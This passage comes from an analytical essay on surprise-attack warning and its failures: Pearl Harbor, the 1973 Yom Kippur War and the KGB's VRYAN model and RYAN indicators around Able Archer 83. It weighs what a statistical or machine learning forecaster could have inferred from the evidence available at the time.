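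A recording of the cabinet's discussions would avoid many of these obstacles because it would reveal reasons as well as movements. But it would still go out of date, ministers may mislead one another, and if the ruler is undecided, there is no decision to record.

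## Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War

Two surprise attacks dominate the study of warning: Japan's raid on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The United States and Israel had better access to their enemies' secrets than most intelligence services ever get, and official inquiries later established much of what their analysts had known and when. Historians can follow the analysts' reasoning almost day by day and see where it failed. The same record can also be used to work out what a program would have concluded had it learned only from information available at the time.

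### The war warning of November 1941

By the autumn of 1941 the United States could read most of Japan's secret diplomatic messages. According to a 1991 article by David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, republished by HistoryNet, Army cryptanalysts broke the cipher machine they called PURPLE in September 1940. From then on they could usually read Tokyo's exchanges with its embassies within a day or so. The army and navy together solved and translated 50 to 75 messages a day, and officers carried the most important ones in locked briefcases to the president and a handful of senior officials. The main Japanese naval code was much harder, and in December 1941 American codebreakers could understand only 10 to 15 per cent of each message in it.

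The diplomatic messages showed that relations were close to breaking point. On 5 November Tokyo told its ambassadors in Washington that it would soon make its "absolutely final proposal", and the US Navy read the message the same day. Tokyo also asked its consulate in Honolulu to report twice a week on the ships in harbour, and to divide the anchorage into smaller areas to give their positions more exactly. The Navy learned that Japanese diplomatic posts were burning their codes. American radio operators noticed that several aircraft carriers had disappeared from Japanese naval traffic.

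Officials in Washington correctly concluded that war was near. On 27 November the Navy Department sent its Pacific commanders a message that began "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning". The message predicted an aggressive move within days against the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (which joins Thailand to Malaya) or Borneo, but did not mention Hawaii. *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, a document from the lifelong-learning institute at George Mason University, reproduces the text.

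Japan attacked or landed in every one of those places before the end of December. As a forecast of Japanese targets, the dispatch had excellent precision but poorer recall, because Japan also attacked Guam, Wake Island, Hong Kong and Hawaii, where many of the people reading it were stationed. Analysts correctly inferred that Japan was about to go to war, but not that its carriers were on their way to Hawaii. Their dominant hypothesis, a drive to the south, was true and accounted for nearly everything they saw, so they had no unexplained evidence that a raid on Hawaii would have accounted for.

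Japan's precautions made the error easier. The strike force crossed the empty North Pacific without using its radios. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Japanese forces changed their call signs three days after the war warning, and stations on land sent false traffic to hide the carriers' location. Lieutenant Commander Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, assumed that silent carriers were in home waters. Kahn points out that the carriers had also gone silent in February and July 1941, and American analysts had guessed correctly that they were being held near Japan. A model trained on those two episodes would have made the same guess in December with some confidence.

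In March 1941 two American officers, Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might reach Hawaiian waters without prior warning from intelligence. But a hypothesis in a staff study helps little unless someone raises its probability when the evidence changes. The army and navy in Hawaii also held separate pieces of the evidence, because both had orders to protect their sources by telling as few people as possible. The navy did not tell the army's intelligence staff about the burning of the codes.

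In *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference*, the historian Richard Frank describes three warnings that American forces missed on the morning of the attack and that might have given the fleet time to prepare. The best known came at 7:02, when radar operators on Oahu detected a large group of aircraft nearly an hour before the first bombs fell. The duty officer knew that American bombers were due from the mainland and told the operators not to worry. His assumption that these were the American bombers was reasonable, but he did not check it by radio.

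### Signals, noise and missing signals

The classic explanation of the surprise at Pearl Harbor is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called evidence that pointed to the enemy's real plan a signal, and evidence that pointed elsewhere, or nowhere, noise. In her account, the Americans had the signals they needed but could not pick them out, because there was so much noise and nothing showed which reports were which. After the attack, the important messages stood out, and investigators wondered how anyone had missed them. In the foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials thought about a few familiar dangers and neglected others.

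Kahn rejects this account. He argues that there were no true signals, because Japan never put the plan into a message that the Americans could have read. Its ambassadors in Washington did not know about it, and no radio message to the strike force mentioned Pearl Harbor. The request for a more exact report on the harbour looks sinister now, but Japan was collecting similar information about Manila, the Panama Canal, San Diego, San Francisco and Seattle. Between 1 August and 6 December the Americans intercepted 59 messages about ship movements in the Philippines and only 20 about Hawaii. A program that ranked likely targets by the number of such messages would have put the Philippines above Hawaii.

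Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing intelligence failures with successes. Dahl finds that success depended less on imagination or better analysis than on precise information about a particular attack and leaders willing to act on it. According to a review published by Air University Press, he believes both were missing before Pearl Harbor.

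If Wohlstetter is right, a machine learning program that ranked every intercept by relevance might have helped. If Kahn and Dahl are right, it would have found nothing, because the plan was not in the intercepts. Kahn has the better case about the decrypted messages, which he examines closely. He says less about evidence other than messages, such as the carriers' disappearance from radio traffic.

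Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, tried to measure how informative that silence was. They divided the Pacific into triangular cells and had a program track the probability that the Japanese carriers were in each one. The program started the carriers at the Sasebo naval base on 26 November and updated the probabilities every twelve hours. In the model, the fleet's target and its orders about how quickly to reach it were unknown. They took five of the six possible targets from a US Army analysis of July 1941, which had omitted Hawaii. They added Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, because other reports had warned that Japan might act "unpredictably".

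They then set by hand the probability of hearing nothing from the carriers in each place if at least one listening station was working: 80 per cent in Japanese home waters and the open ocean, 50 per cent near a target, and 20 per cent near China or the Pacific islands that Japan governed under a mandate. On these figures, silence is strong evidence against a fleet near the mandated islands. But silence is equally likely whether the carriers are at home or crossing the open ocean, so it does not help with the distinction that mattered.

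The model separates these two possibilities through its assumptions about movement. Even a fleet with unhurried orders has only a 40 per cent chance of staying in the same cell for twelve hours, so the chance that it stays in its first cell for ten days is about one in ninety million. The model therefore nearly rules out carriers waiting at their base, which is close to what Layton believed they were doing. Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that the silence carried considerable information and that analysts misread it. This is true within their model, but the two earlier silences, when the carriers did stay near Japan, would have supported a very different assumption about movement.

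The more persuasive part of their argument concerns the relative harm of a missed attack and an alert. They set the harm of an unwarned strike on Oahu at 1 and the harm of an alert there at 0.00001, so an alert is worth calling if it has more than about one chance in 100,000 of preventing the loss. With those values, hardly any analyst's doubts would have justified waiting. They admit that they found no documents from 1941 that would settle the values and relied on their own sense of history. If an alert did a thousand times more harm, because it exhausted crews and halted training, the threshold would rise to 1 per cent, and the exact probability of a raid would start to matter.

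Six months after Pearl Harbor, codebreakers gave the navy the warning it had lacked in December. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* recounts how Joseph Rochefort's team in Hawaii learned to read part of the main Japanese naval code and concluded that Japan would attack Midway Island. They suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages stood for Midway, so they had the garrison falsely report by radio, in plain language, that its water plant had failed. A Japanese message soon said that AF was short of water. The American fleet was waiting and sank four Japanese carriers. Many of the same people worked on intelligence before both attacks, which suggests that the results differed mostly because of what they could read. The water message also produced evidence that passive watching could not, because it made the enemy react in a way that only one hypothesis predicted.

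### The "conception" of 1973

Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, had no such shortage. In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Avi Shlaim (1976) asked why it misread Arab intentions despite ample and accurate information about the Arab armies' movements. Aman learned from aerial photographs and observers on the ceasefire lines that the Egyptian and Syrian armies were in emergency deployment. In late September King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Prime Minister Golda Meir and warned her of an attack. On the night of 4 October Aman intercepted news that Soviet advisers' families were hurriedly leaving Syria. According to another report, Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast. Aman passed much of this material to Israel's leaders but did not interpret it as preparation for war.

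It did so because of a theory that Israelis later called the "conception". The theory held that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and offset the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. It rested on excellent sources and had described Egyptian thinking fairly well. But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided that he could go to war with less. He planned a limited war in which his army would cross the Suez Canal under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, seize a strip of Sinai and force the great powers to restart negotiations. The theory was therefore out of date about a year before the attack, but Aman kept checking whether Egypt had acquired the weapons for the war Sadat no longer intended to fight.

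In goal recognition terms, the true goal was no longer on the list of candidate goals. As a result, according to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Aman, watched Egyptian airfields for signs of the kind of bombing campaign that earlier doctrine prescribed, and judged that Egypt could not be ready until the winter of 1973 at the earliest. The information about the airfields was accurate but irrelevant to an infantry crossing.

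Egypt disguised its build-up as an exercise. It had held annual manoeuvres near the canal since the late 1960s, so Israel had grown used to seeing troops arrive and go home. About a week before the war, Egypt announced a call-up of reservists for the latest exercise, and on 4 October it let Israel learn that it had released 20,000 of them. Aman thought that Syria was building up its forces to defend itself against another Israeli attack, because Israeli pilots had shot down twelve Syrian aircraft on 13 September.

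American agencies' judgement depended partly on Israel's. Shmuel Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (2025) that American intelligence accepted Israel's view that the movements were an exercise and then passed it back to Israel as confirmation. An analyst who treated the two judgements as independent would have counted the same evidence twice. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) acknowledges that the agency had concluded the Arabs would not attack.

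The Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* summarises documents about an intern at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, who believed in September that war was imminent. Her colleagues gradually came to agree, but the rules forbade the agency from issuing finished assessments. When she briefed the CIA on 4 October, its analysts were sceptical. Her success is some evidence that the signals could support a correct inference, although nobody has counted how many interns and analysts wrongly predicted wars.

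The clearest warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat who was spying for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. On the night of 5 October he told Mossad's director in London that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. Israel had planned on at least 48 hours' notice, because most of its soldiers were reservists. The government ordered a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, and the attack began early that afternoon. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

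### Individuals and institutions

The government appointed a commission of inquiry led by Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The Agranat Commission blamed both individuals and the way intelligence work was organized. It recommended removing several officers, including Zeira, his head of research and the head of the Egyptian branch. It also recommended ending Aman's monopoly on national assessments by strengthening research in Mossad and the Foreign Ministry, and adopting procedures to encourage dissent.

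Scholars still disagree about which half of that verdict matters more. Uri Bar-Joseph, the leading historian of the failure, emphasises individuals. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) he argues that Zeira and a few colleagues were unusually rigid in their view and suppressed doubts that might have persuaded others. His most serious charge is that Zeira resisted switching on special listening devices that Israel had planted in Egypt in the days before the war, yet let his superiors believe that the devices were working and had picked up nothing alarming. If so, the chief of staff and the defence minister took the lack of warning from these devices as good evidence of peace when it was not evidence at all. Bar also writes that Israeli intelligence had refrained from using a range of capabilities before the war.

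Shlaim instead looked for psychological and organisational causes of the failure. Aman had no rival able to challenge its estimates, and people who share a well-supported theory tend to fit new facts into it. Two other Israeli writers, Zvi Lanir and Itai Brun, argue that Aman failed because it reasoned by induction, generalising from past behaviour, which works for tracking tanks but cannot detect a change of strategy. Brun recommends structured techniques such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, which scores evidence against several explanations at once.

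Bar-Joseph's account fits the details of October 1973 best. A different head of Aman, with the same reports and theory, might well have switched on the devices and told the chief of staff that he was unsure, and Israel might then have mobilised a day or two earlier. But personality does not explain why the CIA reached the same conclusion, or why the theory had seemed convincing for so long. A machine learning model has no career to protect and would not misreport whether the devices were on, but one that generalised from past behaviour would share the fault that Lanir and Brun describe.

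### Twenty-two call-ups and no war

In the spring of 1973, reports, including one from Marwan, pointed to an Egyptian attack in May. Zeira thought it unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness in what became known as the Blue-White alert. No attack came. Estimates commonly put the cost at around ten million dollars, a painful sum for a small country, and the episode strengthened Zeira's reputation and confidence in the conception. When similar reports arrived in the autumn, Elazar and the ministers had already been through one expensive false alarm.

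It is still unclear whether the alarm was false, because accounts differ on whether Sadat meant to attack in May and postponed it or only wanted Israel to think he would attack. The alert also had benefits that became clear only in October. Azar Gat, an Israeli military historian, notes in *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that during the alert the army moved a reserve armoured brigade to a camp closer to the Golan Heights. In early October, despite Aman's estimate, the army also sent the 7th Armoured Brigade to the Golan, which raised the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat credits these two moves with saving the Golan.

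The May alarm was one of many. Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, reported in his memoir *The Crossing of the Suez* that Egypt had called up and released reservists twenty-two times in 1973 before the October mobilisation. Suppose a program had been trained only on those episodes. Its data would include the size, place and length of each call-up, with every one labelled "no war". War followed none of the 22 call-ups, so a program that simply reproduced that frequency would have put the probability of war in October at zero.

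An event is not impossible just because it has not happened yet. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 24, or about 4 per cent. Adding older episodes would not raise this estimate. In 1960 Egypt moved its army into Sinai before Israel noticed, and the crisis ended without fighting. A similar deployment in 1967 did end in war, but Israel struck first, so it would not count as an Egyptian attack.

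More detailed data on each call-up would not have helped this program much. To learn which features distinguish a real mobilisation from a rehearsal, it needed at least one example of a real mobilisation, and it had none. It could have flagged October as unusual, since Soviet families had not fled during the earlier call-ups, but it could not have learned what their flight meant. Soviet advisers had left Egypt in large numbers in 1972, when Sadat expelled them, and no war had followed.

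To use the Soviet evacuation in a forecast, an analyst would have needed a likelihood ratio from outside the Egyptian record. If the evacuation was ten times as probable before an attack as before an exercise, the estimate rises from 4 to 30 per cent. That factor of ten is a judgement about what the Soviet Union knew and how it would treat its own citizens, and analysts who held the conception could have chosen a factor of two. Zeira later testified that the evacuation troubled him because he could not explain it, but he did not give up the conception.

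Examples from other countries would have given a program some real attacks to learn from. In 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia after presenting its preparations as a Warsaw Pact exercise, and Gat writes that Israeli intelligence knew of this precedent. Adding it to the Egyptian record would have given the program an example of an exercise that concealed an invasion. The program would still have needed a rule for weighing one Soviet case against twenty-two Egyptian ones, and it would have seemed sensible to give the Egyptian cases more weight because they involved the same army on the same canal.

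Zeira defended himself with a story about parrots, which Gat repeats. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue parrot predicts peace, and for thousands of days the blue parrot is right. Zeira asked which one a person would believe. The story shows why accuracy is a poor measure of warning. Over a thousand days with one war, the blue parrot is right 99.9 per cent of the time but has a recall of zero, while the red parrot has perfect recall but a precision of one in a thousand. Because neither parrot's forecast ever changes, neither gives any information about whether the risk of war has changed.

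A forecast of 4 per cent might have been enough to act on. If mobilising cost ten million dollars and would have prevented losses of more than 250 million, it was worth doing at that probability. But the same reasoning would have justified mobilising on each of the previous twenty-two occasions. Reservists were a large part of the Israeli workforce, and, as Ikani notes, leaders feared that a call-up would harm the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. Egypt could hold exercises much more cheaply than Israel could respond to them. Egypt therefore controlled how many false alarms Israel had, and would have controlled what a program learned from them.

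Aman had missed Egypt's decision to go to war because it expected continuity. That failure then became part of the record its analysts learned from, and they were slow to recognise Egypt's later decision to make peace. When Sadat flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 to begin the talks that led to peace, Aman still thought the visit might be part of a deception. Amos Yadlin, a later director of Aman, said the trauma of 1973 had left Israeli intelligence preoccupied with warning of war for decades.

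### Whether surprise is inevitable

Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978) made the most influential case that no reform can prevent such failures. He argued that the evidence before a crisis is usually ambiguous, so analysts have to rely on prior beliefs, which are right most of the time. Every remedy has drawbacks. If analysts assume the worst, their repeated false alarms exhaust the army and people stop listening to them. A permanent devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, becomes a ritual that people learn to ignore. Leaders can also reject good analysis. Betts concluded that reforms can improve performance slightly and that governments should also prepare to survive a surprise.

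Part of this argument applies to any detector, whether a person or a program, because lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms. A better detector could catch more attacks with fewer false alarms, and Betts does not show that such a detector is impossible. The Americans did much better at Midway because they had better information. But before the Yom Kippur War, Egypt deliberately made its real preparations resemble its rehearsals, and when an enemy succeeds in this, a program faces the same trade-off as the analysts did.

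Gat goes further than Betts. He lists thirteen wars between 1904 and 1990 that began with an attempted strategic surprise. They include Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War, as well as the North Korean invasion of 1950, Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. He presents the list as complete, and in all thirteen the attacker achieved surprise. He thinks this weakens explanations based on closed minds, difficult personalities or groupthink, because those faults vary from country to country but the result was the same each time.

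Gat is right that a list with only one outcome cannot show that personality mattered, but it cannot show that any other factor did either. Researchers need examples of both missed and detected attacks to learn what separates them. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that the public probably associates warning with failures like Pearl Harbor. The scholarly literature has a similar bias, which Ikani attributes partly to secrecy, since successes are less visible and often stay classified. She adds that a warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm.

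Gat anticipates the objection and replies that historians know the wars of the twentieth century too well to have overlooked failed surprises, and that an unbroken run of successes is astonishing even if attackers wait for a favourable moment. His reply does not deal with attacks that never took place. Suppose leaders plan twenty surprise attacks but call off seven because the intended victim notices and mobilises. The other thirteen go ahead and succeed. A historian who counts wars will find thirteen successes in thirteen attempts, although warning worked in seven cases out of twenty.

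The list may also be incomplete. On 3 December 1971 Pakistan opened its war with India by bombing Indian airfields, hoping to repeat Israel's success of 1967, but India had sheltered its aircraft and the raids did little damage. Even without that case, thirteen attacks is a small sample. If one surprise attack in five failed, thirteen in a row would still succeed about 5 per cent of the time. The record supports the claim that attackers who choose to go ahead usually achieve surprise, but it is much weaker evidence that warning systems rarely detect plans for war.

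One recent success that became public is the American prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Russian army had presented its build-up as an exercise, and many observers considered it a bluff, but American intelligence publicly predicted the date to within two days. Gat infers from that precision that the Americans probably had a source inside the Russian leadership. Before the Yom Kippur War, Israel had a source inside the Egyptian leadership, Marwan, but his warning came late. According to Gat, Israel had no informer among the thousands of fighters who spent the night preparing for the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

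The literature on surprise attack also contains little about the opposite mistake, in which a government sees preparations for an attack that nobody intends to make. Soviet intelligence, which had a computer model to help it, came close to making this mistake in 1983.

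## Able Archer 83 and the KGB's computer model

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union spent heavily on detecting preparations for an American nuclear attack that nobody in Washington intended. Its leaders had reasons to be nervous. Relations with the United States had collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Ronald Reagan was building up American forces, and NATO was due to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany at the end of 1983. Warsaw Pact intelligence believed that a Pershing could fly 2,500 kilometres and hit command posts near Moscow with little or no warning. The missile's real range was about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

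Much of the evidence about the Soviet response comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The government released the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

### A score for the balance of power

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could not assess the balance with the United States without a computer. The Politburo approved the project, and the KGB began using a model in 1979. Its name, VRYAN, came from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to the Board, military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors Soviet experts thought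 had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

The program reduced all this to one number, which measured Soviet power on a scale where the combined economic, military and political power of the United States was fixed at 100. The KGB's experts considered a score of 60 safe, 70 comfortable and 40 critical. By 1984 the score was 45. If it had fallen below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, a pre-emptive Soviet attack would then follow within weeks, but the Board found no sign that anyone had connected the model to military plans.

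VRYAN was a weighted model, and nothing in the published record suggests that it learned from data. People chose the elements and the weights. The formula is still unknown, but an invented example shows how much such choices matter. Suppose a model has three elements: industry with a weight of 50 per cent, nuclear forces with 30 and food supply with 20. If the Soviet Union has 40 per cent of American industry, 90 per cent of its nuclear strength and 45 per cent of its food supply, the score is 56, which is below the safe level. If the specialists swap the weights of industry and nuclear forces, the same facts give 66. Factors that decided the Second World War, such as industrial output, might deserve much less weight in a nuclear war that could be over in a day.

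The larger problem is that the score measured only relative power. The KGB's analysts inferred intention from it by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. A slump in the Soviet economy would therefore have moved the score closer to a warning, even if American plans had not changed. There was also historical reason to doubt the assumption, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them against the Soviet Union.

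Machine learning would not have removed this assumption. As with Egypt's call-ups in 1973, the record contained no attack for a program to learn from. The program's builders could have added wars between other countries, but would then have had to decide which ones resembled a nuclear attack by the United States.

The Board acknowledged that it was unclear how far VRYAN influenced the Politburo. The leaders reportedly received its results monthly, and nearly all had trained as engineers, so the Board suspected that a model that seemed scientific would have appealed to them. That would be automation bias, but the evidence is circumstantial. American analysts concluded in 1988 only that the model's results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. The Board had not seen the individual data elements, and censors removed most details of the sources who described the model.

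### The search for signs

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its senior officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. The KGB began a worldwide search for signs of an attack. The Board calls both this search and the model VRYAN, but most historians call the search RYAN. Unlike the model, the search looked for events that might follow from an American decision to attack. Officers watched military bases and the offices of senior officials, but also blood banks, slaughterhouses, and the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

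Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described how the search reinforced itself. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German files with commentary, quotes his account that officers abroad were "required to report alarming information" even when they doubted it. These reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more. In February 1983 it told the London office to report every two weeks, whether or not there was anything new.

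The Board gives examples from London in March 1984. The head of the KGB office there had his staff report a cruise missile exercise they had read about in a British newspaper, and the report reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report about cruise missiles. Headquarters also praised the office for a story about a local campaign for blood donors. None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed an attack was near, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken.

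The blood-donor campaign was real, and the report of it may have been accurate, but nobody seems to have asked how often British towns hold such campaigns in peacetime. If they are as common then as before a war, the report was no evidence of an attack. Headquarters rewarded officers for finding items that matched its list, so a rise in matches might mean only that officers were searching harder. Any program that counted their messages would have counted the extra searching as growing danger.

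Some of the misleading evidence came from the Americans. The Board quotes an FBI finding that, in some double-agent operations, American agencies had given the Soviets material that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack. The agencies were trying to deceive Soviet intelligence about other matters or to make their agents look valuable, and apparently nobody considered how the KGB would interpret the material as a whole.

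### Two hundred and ninety-two indicators

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), found in the East German files, sorts the signs into political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic areas. Some signs, such as an order to launch missiles or the president's sudden departure for a nuclear shelter, would be strong evidence if anyone could observe them. Others, such as a full car park at the White House, the arrival of former presidents in Washington, or the closing of large museums, have many innocent explanations.

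By April 1986 the Stasi, the East German security ministry, counted 292 indicators in the catalogue and reported covering 226 of them, or 77 per cent, "though to varying degree". That figure is a poor guide to how well the system would have worked. The Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) acknowledges that there was no reliable way to monitor the enemy's strategic nuclear forces, the weapons that would carry out the attack. Stasi officers also had not yet decided which indicators were the most informative. In the collection's commentary, the former CIA officer Benjamin Fischer notes that neither service seems to have ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights, and nobody knows how many would have been enough to trigger a warning. The computer model did use weights but, unlike the watch list, had no direct evidence of a decision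 to attack.

The Stasi also proposed new indicators, many of which were ambiguous. Either an increase or a decrease in travel between West Germany and West Berlin would count as a sign of tension. Either a reduction or a reinforcement of Western intelligence officers' work abroad was also a sign. Western services that kept to their usual routine were suspicious too, if the situation gave them reason to be busier.

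A change in either direction can be informative, but a sign that raises the probability of attack when it appears must lower it when it is absent. In the earlier example of a neighbouring army, a mobilisation raised the probability of attack from 5 to 14 per cent. Only 5 of the 670 episodes without a mobilisation were attack preparations, so its absence lowers the probability to under 1 per cent. A list on which more activity, less activity and unchanged activity can all count as warnings leaves almost nothing to reassure its user. In practice, the officers' reports were more sensible than the list. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, later said that RYAN amounted to regular reports that one country or another was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union.

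Some of the people in charge saw the danger of false alarms. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks between officers of East German foreign intelligence, which Markus Wolf headed, and Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence branch. Shapkin warned against being deceived by the large number of Western measures and the indicators that hinted at them. He also noted that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily set off every indicator. He therefore wanted to keep only the signs that an attacker could not avoid producing, and said that agents should concentrate on learning of the political decision itself. Relying on unavoidable signs resembles the landmark method in goal recognition, but forces already on alert leave few such signs to observe.

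The KGB set aside 300 posts for RYAN and assigned 50 of them to a new division that was to watch the indicators constantly. Shapkin wanted computers to help evaluate reports as they arrived, but warned the East Germans that, in Soviet experience, badly planned computer projects might never be put into practice. By 1986 the Stasi still only intended to draw up a plan for using computers. The published files contain no sign that a working program ever combined the 292 indicators into an estimate.

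### An exercise that matched the list

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It ended a larger series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge. The researcher Nate Jones, writing in the same collection as Fischer, compared the KGB's catalogue with what NATO did that autumn and found several matches. The table lists some of these matches alongside details from the Board's report.

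| Sign in the KGB's catalogue | What NATO did in autumn 1983 |
|---|---|
| Large airlifts of American troops to Europe in C-5A and C-141 aircraft | Flew 16,000 troops from the United States to Europe under radio silence |
| Issue of protective gear against weapons of mass destruction | Had staff put on protective gear after simulated chemical attacks |
| Activation of reserve command centres | Moved staff to an alternate war headquarters |
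| Requests for permission to use nuclear weapons | Practised new procedures and a new message format for nuclear release |
| Higher combat readiness and use of the NATO alarm system | Simulated the passage from normal readiness to general alert |

The surviving catalogue dates from 1984, so it cannot show exactly what Soviet officers were looking for during the exercise. But the instructions sent to London in February 1983 already described NATO nuclear consultations as a probable stage of immediate preparation for an attack.

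All five signs in the table followed from NATO's decision to hold its autumn exercises, so together they were hardly better evidence of an attack than the exercises themselves. A program that treated them as independent would have greatly overstated the danger. The KGB did not settle how to treat exercises. It excluded activity that belonged to a large staff exercise from two items in its catalogue, but warned in another that troops might be kept at high readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises".

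The suspicion had some basis, since the Soviet Union had itself used an exercise to cover its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. According to the Board, Soviet war plans also assumed that a Warsaw Pact attack on NATO might begin under cover of an exercise. Soviet planners were mirror-imaging when they expected NATO to do the same. Fischer finds the same habit in the economic indicators. The KGB told its officers to watch for the mass slaughter of cattle and the stockpiling of fuel, which he thinks reflected how the Warsaw Pact would prepare for a long war. He suspects that whoever wrote the indicators drew on memories of the German invasion of 1941.

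A program trained on past exercises would have done better than the KGB's model. NATO had held Able Archer every year without attacking anyone, so the program would have correctly put the probability of attack close to zero. The same method would have failed Israel in October 1973. Sadat had decided to attack and Reagan had not, and data from earlier exercises could not have revealed either decision.

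### The Soviet reaction

The Board found that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer 83 went well beyond the usual response to the exercise. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Some air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. The air force suspended nearly all other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. About a third of Soviet air force units took similar measures. The alert was apparently over by 11 November.

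It is hard to infer an intention from such measures. A government might change its nuclear forces' posture to prepare a launch, to show an opponent how serious a situation is, or to protect the weapons from an attack it fears (Perkovich, 2026). Because the Soviet forces took many steps secretly, the Board thought they were either preparing to strike first or trying to secure their ability to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared.

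American commanders did not know most of this. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that some Soviet air units were on higher alert and recommended that American forces not respond in kind. The West learned the extent of the alert only two weeks after the exercise ended. The Board called his decision fortunate but ill-informed. If he had raised American readiness, Soviet observers would have seen a real alert during a simulated one.

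### How American analysts read Soviet fear

In May 1984, in their first formal national estimate on the matter, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They repeated the judgement in August. They considered Soviet talk of war to be propaganda meant to divide NATO and stop the deployment of American missiles. The Soviet Union did have a strong motive to exaggerate its fear, and it was running a large campaign against the missiles.

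The Board thought the analysts' conclusion was wrong, but it objected more to their reasoning. The analysts explained each unusual event separately and never asked how probable the whole set would be if Soviet fear were real. They relied on the absence of a general mobilisation, but did not say what a frightened Soviet Union would do if it wanted to avoid provoking an attack. They also seem to have assumed that units they had no information about had not raised their readiness. Israel's leaders made a similar error in 1973 if, as Bar-Joseph argues, they were reassured by silence from listening devices that were switched off.

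Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told the Board that he had found the Soviet fear hard to believe because he knew how preposterous an American first strike was. He was right about American intentions, but Soviet leaders did not know what he knew. American officials and the KGB both mistakenly assumed that the other side thought as they did. The Americans expected Soviet leaders to see their peaceful intentions, and the KGB expected the United States to attack as Soviet planners might.

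CIA director William Casey sent Reagan a different reading in June 1984, arguing that many of the Soviet measures were too expensive to be bluster. The army had stopped lending trucks and soldiers for the harvest, factories had switched from tractors to tanks, and reservists were serving longer. Casey's argument follows the logic of costly signals, although the Soviet Union may not have meant the West to notice these measures. The secret orders to KGB offices were stronger evidence in one respect, because a government gains little from propaganda that its target is not supposed to see. Analysts accepted in 1985 that the Soviet Union probably had not intended those documents to reach Western intelligence.

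Gordievsky escaped to Britain shortly after that judgement, and his detailed reports persuaded more analysts that the fear had been real. In 1988 the agencies accepted this in an annex that few people were allowed to read. Another estimate, issued that December to a wider audience, repeated the old doubts. The analysts still disagreed, even though they had better evidence about a rival's beliefs than most intelligence services ever obtain.

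### How dangerous November 1983 was

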